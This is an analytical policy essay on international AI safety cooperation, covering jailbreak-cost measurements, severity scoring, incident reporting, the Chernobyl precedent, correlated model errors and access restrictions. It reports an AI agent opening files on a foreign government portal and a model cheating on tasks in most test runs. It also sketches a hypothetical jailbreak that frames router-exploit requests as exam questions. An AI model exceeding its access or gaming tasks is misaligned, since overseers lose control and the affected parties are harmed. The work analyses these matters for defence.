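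Finding a successful attack cost roughly $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and put the cost of finding one above $14,200. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that some of the successful attacks used material anyone could find in about fifteen minutes.

The result does not show that the two stronger models are safe against better attacks. Even for random attacks of the same kind, 1,000 failed attempts rule out only success rates above about 0.3 per cent. A jailbroken model is useful to an attacker only if it is capable enough for the job, so the easiest model to break is not always the most dangerous.

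All four models come from American companies that sell to much the same customers. People everywhere depend on the least careful developer, but the gap of more than a hundredfold between the models arose without a divided market.

### Findings that others can use

A finding can be useful elsewhere even if people there can't compare it with their own. A developer that receives a working jailbreak, for example, can try it. Anthropic tested Amazon's technique on OpenAI's and Moonshot AI's models within three weeks, without a common scale or test.

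Permission to share findings may matter more for safety than shared standards. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, most laboratories exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Anthropic's programme for Fable 5 does not pay researchers, but it does not require them to sign a non-disclosure agreement and lets them report the same jailbreak to other affected developers.

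Comparing test results matters when someone has to decide which fault to repair first or whether a government should intervene, but current results allow little comparison. Gray Swan estimates that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons has a 1.4 per cent chance of succeeding with GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7 per cent chance with Google's Gemini 4 Neon. FAR.AI instead measures the cost in dollars of finding a universal jailbreak, and nobody can convert one measure into the other.

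Rankings also depend on the danger tested. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best in Gray Swan's test of malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.3 per cent of cases. In a test of cheating on tasks, another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8 per cent of runs. A regulator's opinion of Google could therefore depend on which of these tests it saw.

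#### Scoring an invented jailbreak

The severity scale that Anthropic proposed on 30 June was meant to let developers and governments discuss a fault in the same terms. Two of its four criteria rate what a jailbreak gives an attacker, and the other two rate how easy it is to use and to find. In a fuller draft, Anthropic adds the scores to give a level from CJS-0, "informational", to CJS-4, "critical". Each level is several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the level, for instance if no quick repair exists, but may not lower it.

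In November the Frontier Model Forum published version 1.0 of a very similar framework, which scores each criterion from 0 to 3. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes it in detail.

Suppose a researcher in Jakarta finds that a hosted model will look for flaws in internet routers, and write code to exploit them, if she words the request as an exam question in Indonesian. She might score her finding like this:

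| Criterion | What she found | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The model finds flaws that other available models miss, but an expert has to discard many false leads | 2 |
| Scope | It works on several makers' routers, but for no other kind of attack | 1 |
| Ease of deployment | It works about one time in three, and the user has to correct the model | 2 |
| Ease of discovery | Nobody has published it, but she needed only an ordinary account | 1 |

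The total is 6 out of 12, but the scores involve judgement. If another assessor differed by up to one point on each criterion, the total could be anywhere from 2 to 10. Assessors in different countries would need many worked examples before their scores were comparable.

The total can also change over time. If someone posts the jailbreak's wording publicly, ease of discovery rises to 3 and the total to 8. If a free model can find and exploit the same flaws six months later, capability gain falls to 0. The Forum treats capability gain as a ceiling on the other criteria, so the jailbreak drops to the bottom of the scale however easy it is to use. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, the 2021 flaw in Log4j. A jailbreak that led a model to find it in December 2021 would have been severe, because Anthropic assumes that no other tool could do so then. The same behaviour would score zero today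 because every scanner detects the flaw.

A moving baseline makes sense for one market but is harder to apply across several, because which models are "widely available" depends on where the attacker lives. Downloadable models are available almost everywhere, but some hosted ones are not. Two governments could agree on every fact about the Jakarta finding and still score it differently because their residents can use different models. If China made licences for new open-weight releases hard to obtain under its draft export rules, these baselines would differ even more.

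#### An error in a common scale

A common standard can also spread a mistake to everyone who adopts it. Scoring jailbreaks by what they add to the help available from existing models carries one such risk. If one careless developer's model provides dangerous help, a jailbreak of a better-defended model with similar abilities scores zero because it adds nothing new. Each developer could then cite the others' weaknesses as a reason to delay fixing its own. The Forum partly guards against this by stressing that a jailbreak that scores zero can still be harmful, and that developers should still handle it through their ordinary procedures.

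Something similar has already happened with compute thresholds. China's draft uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, which comes from a 2023 US executive order. The US had already dropped the threshold when it appeared in China's draft, and Epoch AI's estimates suggest that no Chinese model released by then had used enough compute to reach it.

Another objection is that large companies will write rules that suit themselves. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* describes Anthropic as bidding to write rules that the whole industry may have to follow. On Anthropic's own tests, Amazon's jailbreak would score at or near zero for capability gain, so Anthropic's scoring scale would have settled the June dispute in its own favour. Scoring jailbreaks by capability gain is still sound, because fixing one protects nobody if attackers can get the same help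 from other models already on sale. But the company whose model has the fault should not be the only one to measure what those other models can do. A government institute could run the same comparison.

The Forum is taking comments on the scale until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on version 1.0 before then. Kumari notes in *Explained* that the scale covers attempts to get past cybersecurity safeguards, so it would not help with a jailbreak for biological weapons. The Forum members she names are OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. A Chinese developer could adopt the scale, but would have had no part in deciding what "critical" means.

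### Telling the country affected

In August 2026 OpenAI learned that one of its agents had opened files on an Australian government portal. It told the Australian government on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days later. Unless Australian officials had noticed the intrusion themselves, they could not spend that time checking what the agent had read, changing passwords or warning other agencies with similar portals.

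Other rules on reporting give an idea of how long this is:

| Rule or case | First report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| International Health Regulations | Within 24 hours of assessing an event, with 48 hours for the assessment | World Health Organization |
| EU cybersecurity directive (NIS2) | Within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident | National authorities |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Within 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | The EU's AI Office |
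| California's frontier AI law (SB 53) | Within 15 days for a critical safety incident | The state's emergency services office |
| OpenAI and the Australian portal | After 10 to 40 days | The Australian government |

None of the deadlines in the table would clearly have required OpenAI to tell Australia. Developers report to EU authorities under the European code and to state authorities under California's law. California's definition of a critical incident is also narrow. For example, it covers a loss of control over a model only if someone dies or is injured. A developer could comply with both without telling the affected government, which might then learn of the incident from the news.

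Australia is an American ally, and Australians can buy OpenAI's products, but this open trade in AI did not bring a prompt warning. Two governments that allow no trade in AI models could still require their developers to warn each other's cybersecurity agencies.

Developers fairly object to very short deadlines because early reports are often wrong. An engineer who sees an agent open a strange file may need days to learn whether the agent had permission. The EU's cybersecurity directive deals with this by asking for a brief warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. A warning can also reveal an unfixed vulnerability, so it should go first to an agency that can keep it confidential.

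Mengesha proposes settling such questions in advance. A public authority would keep a registry of possible emergencies, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for responding to each. OpenAI, for example, might have filed a promise to warn any government within a day of learning that its agent had entered that government's systems. Companies could also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act. Mengesha expects resistance, because a company that commits to a response in writing has less room to negotiate later. A single national registry would not have solved the Australian problem unless foreign governments could read the relevant entries.

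### Whether differing rules reward the weakest

When rules differ between countries, a developer may move its work to the country with the most permissive rules. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) call this regulatory venue shopping in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*. They recommend that countries adopt overlapping but not identical rules that refer to the same technical standards.

Such pressure is clearest in Anthropic's own policy. Mengesha notes that the policy allows the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. One careless competitor, in any country, could therefore weaken protection at a more careful company. Mengesha also cites experiments in which players must jointly pay enough to avert a disaster. When they do not know how much is enough, they stop contributing, even though they would all prefer to cooperate. A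 shared threshold could reduce that uncertainty for developers, though they have much more at stake than players in a laboratory.

Differing rules can also raise standards. A developer that wants European customers has to meet European duties, and may find it cheaper to build one model for everyone than to maintain two. This only works if the developer can sell in Europe. A company that other rules keep out of Europe has no commercial reason to satisfy European regulators, so a divided market weakens one of the main forces that could raise standards without any agreement.

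Separate regimes let people compare the results of different rules. If Europe requires early incident reports and another country does not, researchers could check whether faults are repaired sooner in Europe. But both places would need to define incidents and measure repair time the same way. Governments would probably learn more from different rules with common measurements than from either uniform rules or complete separation, at least while nobody knows which rules work.

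### What rivals can share without giving away capabilities

The last step in the argument is that a divided market makes agreement harder, partly because of governments' motives and partly because of secrecy. Governments that restrict each other's access to AI usually do so to protect an advantage, and some safety research could give that advantage away. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish four risks. Joint work might make AI in general more capable, help a rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give a hostile partner a chance to do damage, for example by planting a backdoor in shared software.

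They then judge four areas of research against these risks.

| Area | Example | Main difficulty between rivals | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors may see other equipment; a partner may plant a way to cheat | Easier |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | States may bend the rules to their own advantage | Easier |
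| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster | A partner can use it for other purposes or tamper with it | Harder |
| Evaluations | Testing a model's ability to attack networks | Good tests reveal how to get the most from a model | Harder |

Verification is easier than evaluation because it confirms a claim already made, while an evaluation may uncover abilities nobody knew about. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries could photograph each other's territory from the air, but only with approved sensors of a fixed resolution. An AI agreement could similarly let inspectors confirm the size of a training run without seeing the training method. Bucknall and colleagues suggest guarding against hidden ways to cheat by developing verification tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws in them.

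Sharing evaluations is risky partly because testers look for ways to get a model's best performance, and a rival could use the same techniques to improve its own model. For example, telling models to "think step by step" greatly improved their answers on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products. The risk applies mainly to tests for dangerous abilities. Tests for false or biased content reveal little that would help a rival, and partners who know other languages are especially useful for this kind of testing.

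By these criteria, incident reports and severity scales are among the easiest things to share. A Chinese developer could tell an American one that it had found a critical jailbreak in a certain class of safeguards and fixed it in nine days, without revealing anything about how to train a model. Sharing the jailbreak itself is harder, because a hostile recipient could use it before the other side had fixed its models.

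The United States set a precedent for sharing safety technology with an enemy in the early 1960s, when it explained to the Soviet Union the basic design of the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The locks could be described without revealing anything about the weapons, and both sides gained if neither had an accident. Many AI safeguards can't be shared without also sharing capabilities. Training a model to follow human preferences, for instance, makes it both safer and more useful.

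These judgements rest on reasoning and historical cases. Bucknall and colleagues did not measure how much capability leaks from joint projects, and they left the benefits of cooperation in each area to later work. They also found that states can capture standards bodies. For example, China could require foreign companies to follow international telecommunications standards that Chinese companies had largely shaped, though Bucknall and colleagues consider such misuse exceptional.

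### What the international bodies have shared

A divided market has not prevented companies from signing shared safety commitments. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024, and the United States put it on a trade blacklist eight months later. But METR lists twelve companies with published safety policies, and none is Chinese. Several leading Chinese developers have signed separate commitments drawn up by a government-linked institute in Beijing.

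**The safety institutes' network** has shared the most technical material. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, formed it in November 2024 and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. The members have exchanged test questions, methods and results, including those of the multilingual tests. Their first joint exercise used evaluation software from Britain and Singapore. China is not a member. Its researchers can read the published results and use the British software, which is open source, but they cannot see what members tell each other privately about closed models.

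**The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models**, published in July 2025, has developers share more sensitive information with fewer people. Developers that sign its safety chapter give the AI Office a risk framework and a report on each of their most powerful models, but they have to publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. The code therefore helps the regulator learn from developers much more than it helps developers learn from each other. The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included no Chinese companies, and Meta had refused to sign.

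More than 100 participants from 11 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on the research priorities in the Singapore Consensus of May 2025. The priorities cover assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after release. The document shows that researchers from rival countries see many of the same problems, but it contains no test results or incident reports.

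**Chinese proposals** centre on the United Nations. The World Internet Conference report lists a governance initiative, an action plan, two versions of a safety framework and the proposed World AI Cooperation Organization. It criticises export controls for making countries less willing to cooperate, and argues that they have failed to stop AI from spreading. Eleven months later, China proposed export controls of its own. Through these proposals, Beijing has shared mostly principles and regulatory texts. These can still be useful, since a foreign regulator can copy a rule on labelling AI-generated images without access to the model that made them.

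**The US–China dialogue** is the most direct link between the two blocs. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, as Axios reported. Nothing either side learned through the channel appears to have become public by early December, though it may have carried warnings privately, as such channels are meant to. Its value also depends on developers promptly reporting incidents to their own governments. The United States could not have warned China of an incident like the one in Australia until OpenAI had told the US government.

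A single worldwide agreement on all this is unlikely while governments treat AI as a source of power. Partial agreements can start with whoever is willing. The institutes can agree on testing, the developers on a severity scale, and two governments on a hotline. But partial agreements also leave gaps and duplicate work, and Faveri and colleagues describe companies that no longer know which of many frameworks to follow. Overlapping agreements are most useful when one group adopts another's definitions. For example, if the EU accepted reports that used the Forum's scale, and the US–China channel used it too, a "critical" jailbreak would mean roughly the same thing in all three places.

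### Nuclear operators after Chernobyl

Nuclear power gives some idea of whether lessons can spread across a market that stays divided. In the 1980s, Western governments restricted exports of strategic technology, including nuclear equipment, to the Soviet bloc, and the two sides built different kinds of reactor.

Safety lessons failed to spread even within the Soviet Union before the Chernobyl accident of 26 April 1986. In 1983, engineers running tests at the Ignalina plant found that inserting the control rods, which should slow the reaction, could briefly speed it up. Chernobyl had the same type of reactor, but the warning led to no effective change there. The Soviet government did not publicly announce the accident until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish plant had detected the radiation that day.

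Governments responded within months with a convention that requires a state to notify others at once of an accident whose radiation could cross its borders. Plant operators went further and met in Moscow in May 1989 to found the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), with regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo. Members report faults and near misses to each other, and teams of engineers from other companies inspect each plant. WANO keeps the inspection reports confidential so operators can be frank. In 1990 international agencies introduced a common scale for nuclear events, from 0 to 7, with each level about ten times as severe as the one below.

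Western export restrictions on the Soviet bloc and its successors lasted until 1994, so this exchange began while the market was still divided. Lessons can therefore be shared across a divided market. It helped that the Cold War was ending, and that much of what operators shared concerned training, maintenance and control-room decisions, which apply to many designs.

It is harder for AI developers to be open about safety problems than it is for nuclear operators. OpenAI and DeepSeek compete for many of the same users, whereas a power station in Ukraine did not compete for customers with one in Georgia or Japan. A description of a jailbreak can also be used to attack a model, while a description of a faulty valve is of little use to an attacker. And every reactor has a known operator who can receive a warning, but nobody knows who is running most copies of an open-weight model.

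Nuclear operators also knew that an accident at one plant could close the others. After the Chernobyl accident in the Soviet Union, Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and Italy shut its remaining reactors. AI companies have faced less of this shared risk so far. When Fable 5 was unavailable for 18 days, its competitors could take on its customers.

Sharing a lesson does not ensure that anyone acts on it. The nuclear industry knew that a storm had flooded part of the Blayais plant in France in December 1999 and damaged safety equipment, but in March 2011 a tsunami disabled the backup power at Fukushima, whose operator belonged to the World Association of Nuclear Operators. An exchange of AI safety lessons would face the same problem even if every developer took part, so it would need inspectors who return to check what a company changed. They could ask how long staff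 took to notice a fault, which monitor missed it and whether the repair held. The answers would do little to help a competitor build a stronger model, and the inspectors could come from companies with no customers in the country they visited.

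## When restricting access makes AI safer

Nuclear operators could exchange safety lessons because few people can do harm with advice on running a power station. A capable AI model is useful to criminals as well as customers, so excluding people from using it may prevent more harm than the resulting loss of knowledge causes, which would make the sixth premise false.

The case for restriction is that it keeps out hostile users, gives defenders time to repair their systems, makes models harder to copy and denies help to a rival's armed forces. A government or developer can pursue these aims by excluding countries, by verifying each user's identity, or by limiting what a model will do for all users. Evidence that one method works does not show that the others do.

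### Fewer hostile users

A small number of people would cause most of the serious harm from a model that is good at hacking, and where users live may help predict which of them are attackers. Suppose that 40 per cent of would-be attackers, but only 5 per cent of honest users, live in one group of countries. An account there is then about 13 times as likely to belong to an attacker as an account elsewhere. Prosecutors can charge a fraudster in Ohio, but police in those countries may also refuse to cooperate, so blocking access could be the only sanction available.

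This argument depends on country blocks stopping attackers, who have more reason than most people to get around them. Attackers can hide their location or buy access from a reseller, and Anthropic has found accounts reselling access to Claude. OpenAI and Anthropic both accuse Chinese laboratories of using their models on a large scale despite the blocks, according to *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026). Neither company appears to have published an estimate of how many attackers its country blocks keep out.

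Verifying users' identities lets a developer exclude a fraudster in Ohio and admit a hospital in Nairobi. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) describes a trusted access programme in which Anthropic reserves its most sensitive capabilities for vetted users. Applicants can lie, and attackers can steal an approved user's password, but both are harder than making a computer appear to be in another country.

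The best-measured restrictions are limits on what a model will do. FAR.AI's comparison showed that strong safeguards can make a model more than a hundred times as expensive to jailbreak as a weakly protected one. These safeguards hinder attackers in every country, including the developer's own.

### Time for defenders

If a new model can find software flaws faster than people can, defenders benefit from having it first. Project Glasswing was meant to provide this head start, and by June 2026 it had given Mythos to institutions in about 15 countries, including Japan and South Korea. The White House has also sought time to prepare. According to Mondaq, an executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary review in which the government can examine a model for up to 30 days before release.

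The head start lasts until attackers can get a similar model elsewhere. CAISI found in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, and in July it judged GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, comparable to an American model released about six months earlier (National Law Review). The gap may be smaller for some tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of programming work, DeepSeek reports 90.6 per cent for its V4.1 Flash, compared with 89.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Developers have reasons to publish flattering results, but even CAISI's figures suggest that restricting an American model gives defenders a head start of only months.

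A head start of a few months could be valuable for a web browser that updates itself, but less so for hospital equipment that has gone years without an update. Glasswing gained this time by giving access to selected organisations, chosen mostly for their role in defence. The June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 excluded people by nationality, which cut off defenders in allied countries along with any attackers. Excluding people by country therefore tends to shorten the head start for defenders abroad.

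### Copying a model through its answers

Distilling a model means training another model on its answers. This doesn't give the copier the original weights, and the copy is usually worse than the original, but distillation can be much cheaper than developing the same abilities independently.

A model distilled from another may have the original's abilities without its safeguards. The original's safety classifiers stay on the provider's servers, and whoever makes the copy decides which refusals to train into it and may publish its weights. Preventing distillation could therefore keep dangerous abilities behind classifiers for longer and give defenders more time to prepare.

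Blocking China did not prevent the distillation that OpenAI and Anthropic allege, though it may have made it slower and more expensive. Both companies compete with the laboratories they accuse, so their claims need independent confirmation. If the claims are true, checks on identity and behaviour seem more promising than a country block. A copier needs many requests, often from many accounts, and a provider can look for that pattern in any country. Limits on dangerous answers help less, because a copier can ask the same harmless questions as a programmer, such as how to sort a list.

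### A rival's armed forces

A military could use a frontier model to find flaws in an enemy's networks or to sort intelligence reports. The case for restricting access to model weights is strong, because nobody can withdraw a model from a military's own computers. The case is weaker for a hosted model, because officers who use one reveal their questions to a foreign company.

China's armed forces can also use Chinese models, so blocking their access to American ones would deny them an advantage of about six to eight months, on CAISI's estimates. There appears to be no public evidence that a country block on a hosted model has denied a military anything it needed. The case for chip controls is better. Neil Shah of the research firm Counterpoint told Gordon that these controls explain why Chinese developers are not at the cutting edge. An ownership rule like Anthropic's would catch front companies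 that a block on Chinese addresses would miss.

Whether the world is safer when one country's military is weaker is a political question, and studies of how models behave cannot answer it.

### Separate systems and shared faults

Another argument for division is that it encourages countries to build different systems. If everyone relies on one model, a single fault or jailbreak can affect them all at once. Arthur Mensch, co-founder of the French developer Mistral, cites the June shutdown as a reason for Europe to build its own models, according to ITPro's *Europe must invest in its own AI companies*. If models from different countries had different faults, one could keep working when another failed, or be used to catch the other's mistakes.

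Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that relying on one system can do harm even without a sudden failure. In their model, two firms each hire one person. Each firm can use its own ranking of the candidates or a more accurate algorithmic ranking available to both. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the remaining candidate it ranks highest.

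An invented example shows how the better ranking can give a worse result. Two candidates are good and one is bad. Each firm's own ranking puts the bad candidate first 10 per cent of the time and second 30 per cent of the time. The algorithm does so only 5 and 28 per cent of the time. If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the top two people on the same list, so one of them hires the bad candidate whenever he is first or second:

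0.05 + 0.28 = 33 per cent

If they use independent rankings, the firm that chooses first makes a bad hire 10 per cent of the time. Otherwise, the other firm makes one if its own list puts the bad candidate first, or puts him second behind the person already hired:

0.10 + 0.90 × (0.10 + 0.30 ÷ 2) = 32.5 per cent

The firms do slightly better with the less accurate rankings, because the second hire is then based on a separate ranking. Yet each firm would choose the algorithm whatever the other did. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two fairly general conditions on the rankings, there is always a more accurate algorithm that has this effect.

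Later work suggests that the loss may be small or avoidable. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds that such a hiring market can lose only a limited amount of welfare, and does not consider the risk grave. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that a shared system could combine many independent rankings and so do at least as well as separate firms. The hiring model also assumes that firms compete for the same people, and there is no obvious equivalent when two banks ask an AI model to check their software. The value of an independent second opinion does carry over to AI safety, but it depends on how often models make the same mistakes.

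#### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how often more than 350 models made the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend in a group that included Chinese models.

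Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models as judges that choose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each wrong about 8 per cent of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. For two models with error rate p and correlation ρ, the chance that both are wrong is:

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If their errors were independent, two models would both be wrong in about 0.6 per cent of cases. At a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong in nearly 5 per cent, so a second model misses most of the first model's errors. Models from different companies shared about as many errors as models from the same company. Small open-weight models shared few errors with the frontier models but were wrong much more often.

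*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) disputes an earlier finding that models give nearly identical answers to creative prompts. It shows that 20 to 32 per cent of answer pairs with different ideas had still counted as similar.

#### Chinese and American models

Hossain and colleagues did not test a Chinese frontier model. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on faults shared by American and Chinese models. Models that write code sometimes tell the user to install a software package that does not exist. An attacker can register the invented name and publish malicious code under it. Churilov gave about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models, two from Anthropic and one each from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek.

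The five models invented 2,282 package names in total, including 104 that all five invented. Those 104 made up under 5 per cent of the names but about 42 per cent of the times a model suggested a non-existent package. The overlap was greatest between DeepSeek V3.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, and was larger than that between Anthropic's two models. An attacker who registered one of the shared names could therefore reach users of both American and Chinese models. Such attacks seem rare so far, since people had registered only about 1 per cent of all the invented names within six months, and not necessarily to attack anyone.

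The models differ more on questions about China. *CIBuzzBench* (2026) asked them to match Chinese internet slang with English equivalents. When GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were wrong, they mostly chose a phrase with a similar use but a different meaning or tone. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.7-Max were more likely to choose a literal translation. *Knowing Is Not Telling* (2026) tested models on peoples who live on both sides of a border, such as the Lahu, and found a fault it calls "political substitution" only in models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Chinese models may be less distinct in their general values, however. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, 2025) tested eight models, including two from DeepSeek, and found that most leaned towards American culture unless told otherwise.

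Chinese and American models are therefore only partly independent. They seem least independent in programming, the skill that matters most for cyberattacks, perhaps because developers in both countries train on much the same public code. Distillation would make the models more alike, so a restriction that prevented it would also increase diversity.

New national models may add less variety than one would expect from their number, because some are built on the same model, Alibaba's Qwen. The United Arab Emirates built K2 Think on Qwen, and Singapore moved SEA-LION to a Qwen base, according to National Law Review. Qwen was also the base for 46.8 per cent of the 1,845 models that South Korean accounts published on the sharing site Hugging Face between January and August 2026 (Global Times' *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases*).

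Diversity among AI models is also a weak reason to restrict access. A bank can check one model's work with another only if it has access to both. Restriction may lead developers to build a second model, but the users who would benefit most from comparing the two may be unable to do so.

### Displacement

The main argument against restricting access is that people who lose one model will use another, possibly with weaker safeguards and less supervision. Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, develops this argument in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. He is mainly concerned with proposals to restrict open-weight models, which countries without large data centres depend on. If governments offer no supervised alternative, he expects such restrictions to increase unofficial use, make countries more dependent on foreign cloud companies, and push users to providers outside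 Western regulation.

Gomes compares three policies. Restriction alone drives activity to places where few people can audit it. Restriction combined with a supervised alternative, such as subsidised access to a monitored cloud service, keeps more of that activity visible. He prefers a third policy, in which models stay open but chips contain tamper-resistant components that record or limit how people use them. He accepts that older chips without these components would remain in use for years.

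His evidence for displacement is mostly indirect:

- American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. This shows that people evade controls on hardware, but not what users do when they lose a model.
- In a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 per cent knew or suspected that employees used public AI tools that their employers had prohibited. Those employees evaded a company's ban, not a country's. Many public tools are hosted services, whose providers can still monitor them.
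- Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025. The number would probably have grown without any restrictions, because the models are free and useful.

None of this evidence comes from tracking users before and after they lose access. Displacement is still plausible, since someone who needs help with programming will not stop working because one model disappears. Where users go depends on what the government restricts. People who lose a hosted model may turn to downloaded ones, while some who lose open-weight models may turn to hosted services, where the provider can see more of what they do. Gomes accepts that restrictions can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities, and argues only that displacement may cancel the gain.

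### Whether use moved to Chinese models after June 2026

The June order was a natural test of displacement, and much of the data comes from OpenRouter, a platform that lets developers send requests to models from many companies. An anonymous analysis, *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), calculated each company's weekly share of the text that users sent through it, measured in tokens. It concluded that Z.ai, which released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, had taken most of the share that Anthropic lost. Adding up the shares of all the Chinese developers it lists gives a different impression:

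| Week in June 2026 | Anthropic | Z.ai | Four other Chinese developers | All five Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 | 19.1% | 0% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| 9–15 (shutdown on the 12th) | 20.7% | 0% | 67.6% | 67.6% |
| 16–22 | 17.7% | 4.7% | 62.5% | 67.2% |
| 23–29 | 17.6% | 6.7% | 59.1% | 65.8% |

Anthropic lost some share, but the Chinese developers' combined share did not rise, because Z.ai gained less than DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent together lost. Individual customers may still have moved from Fable 5 to GLM-5.2, but the totals show no general shift to Chinese models that month. Z.ai's release also came only four days after the order, so the effects of the two can't be separated.

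Chinese models had become popular on OpenRouter well before June. Park cites CNBC figures showing that they handled 4.5 per cent of American companies' tokens on the platform in the first half of 2025 and at least 30 per cent in every week from 8 February 2026. The highest weekly share reported by early July was 46 per cent, and Fortune (2026) reports a record of 58 per cent by mid-July. The order may have contributed to that later rise, but Fable 5 was available again by then, and Fortune attributes the trend to price and performance. In October, DeepSeek charged as little as 15 cents per million input tokens, compared with $4 for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026).

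The Chinese lead also looks larger in tokens than in requests. Global Times' *DeepSeek’s V4.1-Flash-1017 model tops global weekly usage rankings* reports that Chinese models processed 93.5 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the week of 19 October and American models 22.5 trillion. The ratio is about four to one, though the two figures together cover only 62 per cent of the platform's total. Two weeks earlier, Chinese models received 48 per cent of requests, against 40.3 per cent for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic combined. Cheap and free models attract jobs that use a lot of text, so token counts overstate how many people or companies have switched.

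OpenRouter also attracts developers who like to compare models and prices. Its figures leave out people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly, companies with their own contracts, and anyone who runs a downloaded model. Other measures also show growth, but from a different base. The payments company Ramp found that 6.1 per cent of its customers that spend on AI paid for platforms serving open models in July, up from 4.5 per cent in January (Fortune, 2026). Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads from Hugging Face by spring 2026, according to 龙, in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*.

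Many of these users are still partly observed. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ pazarında Çin rüzgarı sürüyor* reports that more than 40 companies offer one version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash through OpenRouter. A company that hosts the model can monitor requests, even if DeepSeek cannot. But the host may have no team looking for misuse, and it cannot retrain the original model when it finds a fault.

### Comparing the benefits and harms

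Restriction lowers risk when:

M > L + D

M is the harm from misuse that the restriction prevents. L is the added harm from faults that the developer finds late or never because it has lost users and testers. D is the added harm from displacement, including harm to defenders who have to use a weaker tool. D is negative if people move to a safer model.

The misuse prevented has three parts:

M = H × k × u

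H is the harm that hostile people in the excluded countries would do with the model if they had access. The restriction stops them from using the model for a share k of that harm, and u is the share of the blocked harm for which they have no adequate substitute. If they can all download an equally useful model, the restriction prevents no harm, even if it blocks every attacker.

The values below are invented, and harm is in arbitrary units per year.

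| | Cyber-capable model at release | The same model once a similar one is downloadable | Ordinary chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential harm, H | 1,000 | 1,000 | 20 |
| Share kept out, k | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Share with no substitute, u | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| **Misuse prevented, M** | **240** | **30** | **0.6** |
| Harm from lost learning, L | 40 | 40 | 0.5 |
| Harm from displacement, D | 60 | 60 | 10 |
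| **Effect of restriction on harm** | **Falls by 140** | **Rises by 70** | **Rises by 9.9** |

For the cyber-capable model, the result depends most on whether attackers have a substitute. With the other values fixed, restriction stops being worthwhile when u falls below one third. Anthropic and the US government disagreed in June about whether attackers had a substitute, and testers can investigate this by giving the same task to other available models.

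H is harder to estimate. Someone who thinks the model could help cause a catastrophe might set H at 10,000, and restriction would then prevent more harm than it caused even if u were only 10 per cent. It is hard to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened from past attacks, so people who agree on every test result may still disagree about whether to restrict access.

For the ordinary chatbot, the result depends more on the relative safety of the replacement than on any estimate of misuse. The table assumes that ten million people move to another chatbot, which causes one additional serious harm per million users each year. If the replacement were equally safe, D would be zero and the two sides would almost cancel out. If it were safer, restriction would reduce harm, but little of that reduction would come from keeping out criminals.

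L is small in both examples, which assumes that the excluded country has few of the model's users and no rare specialists.

### Restrictions that keep some learning

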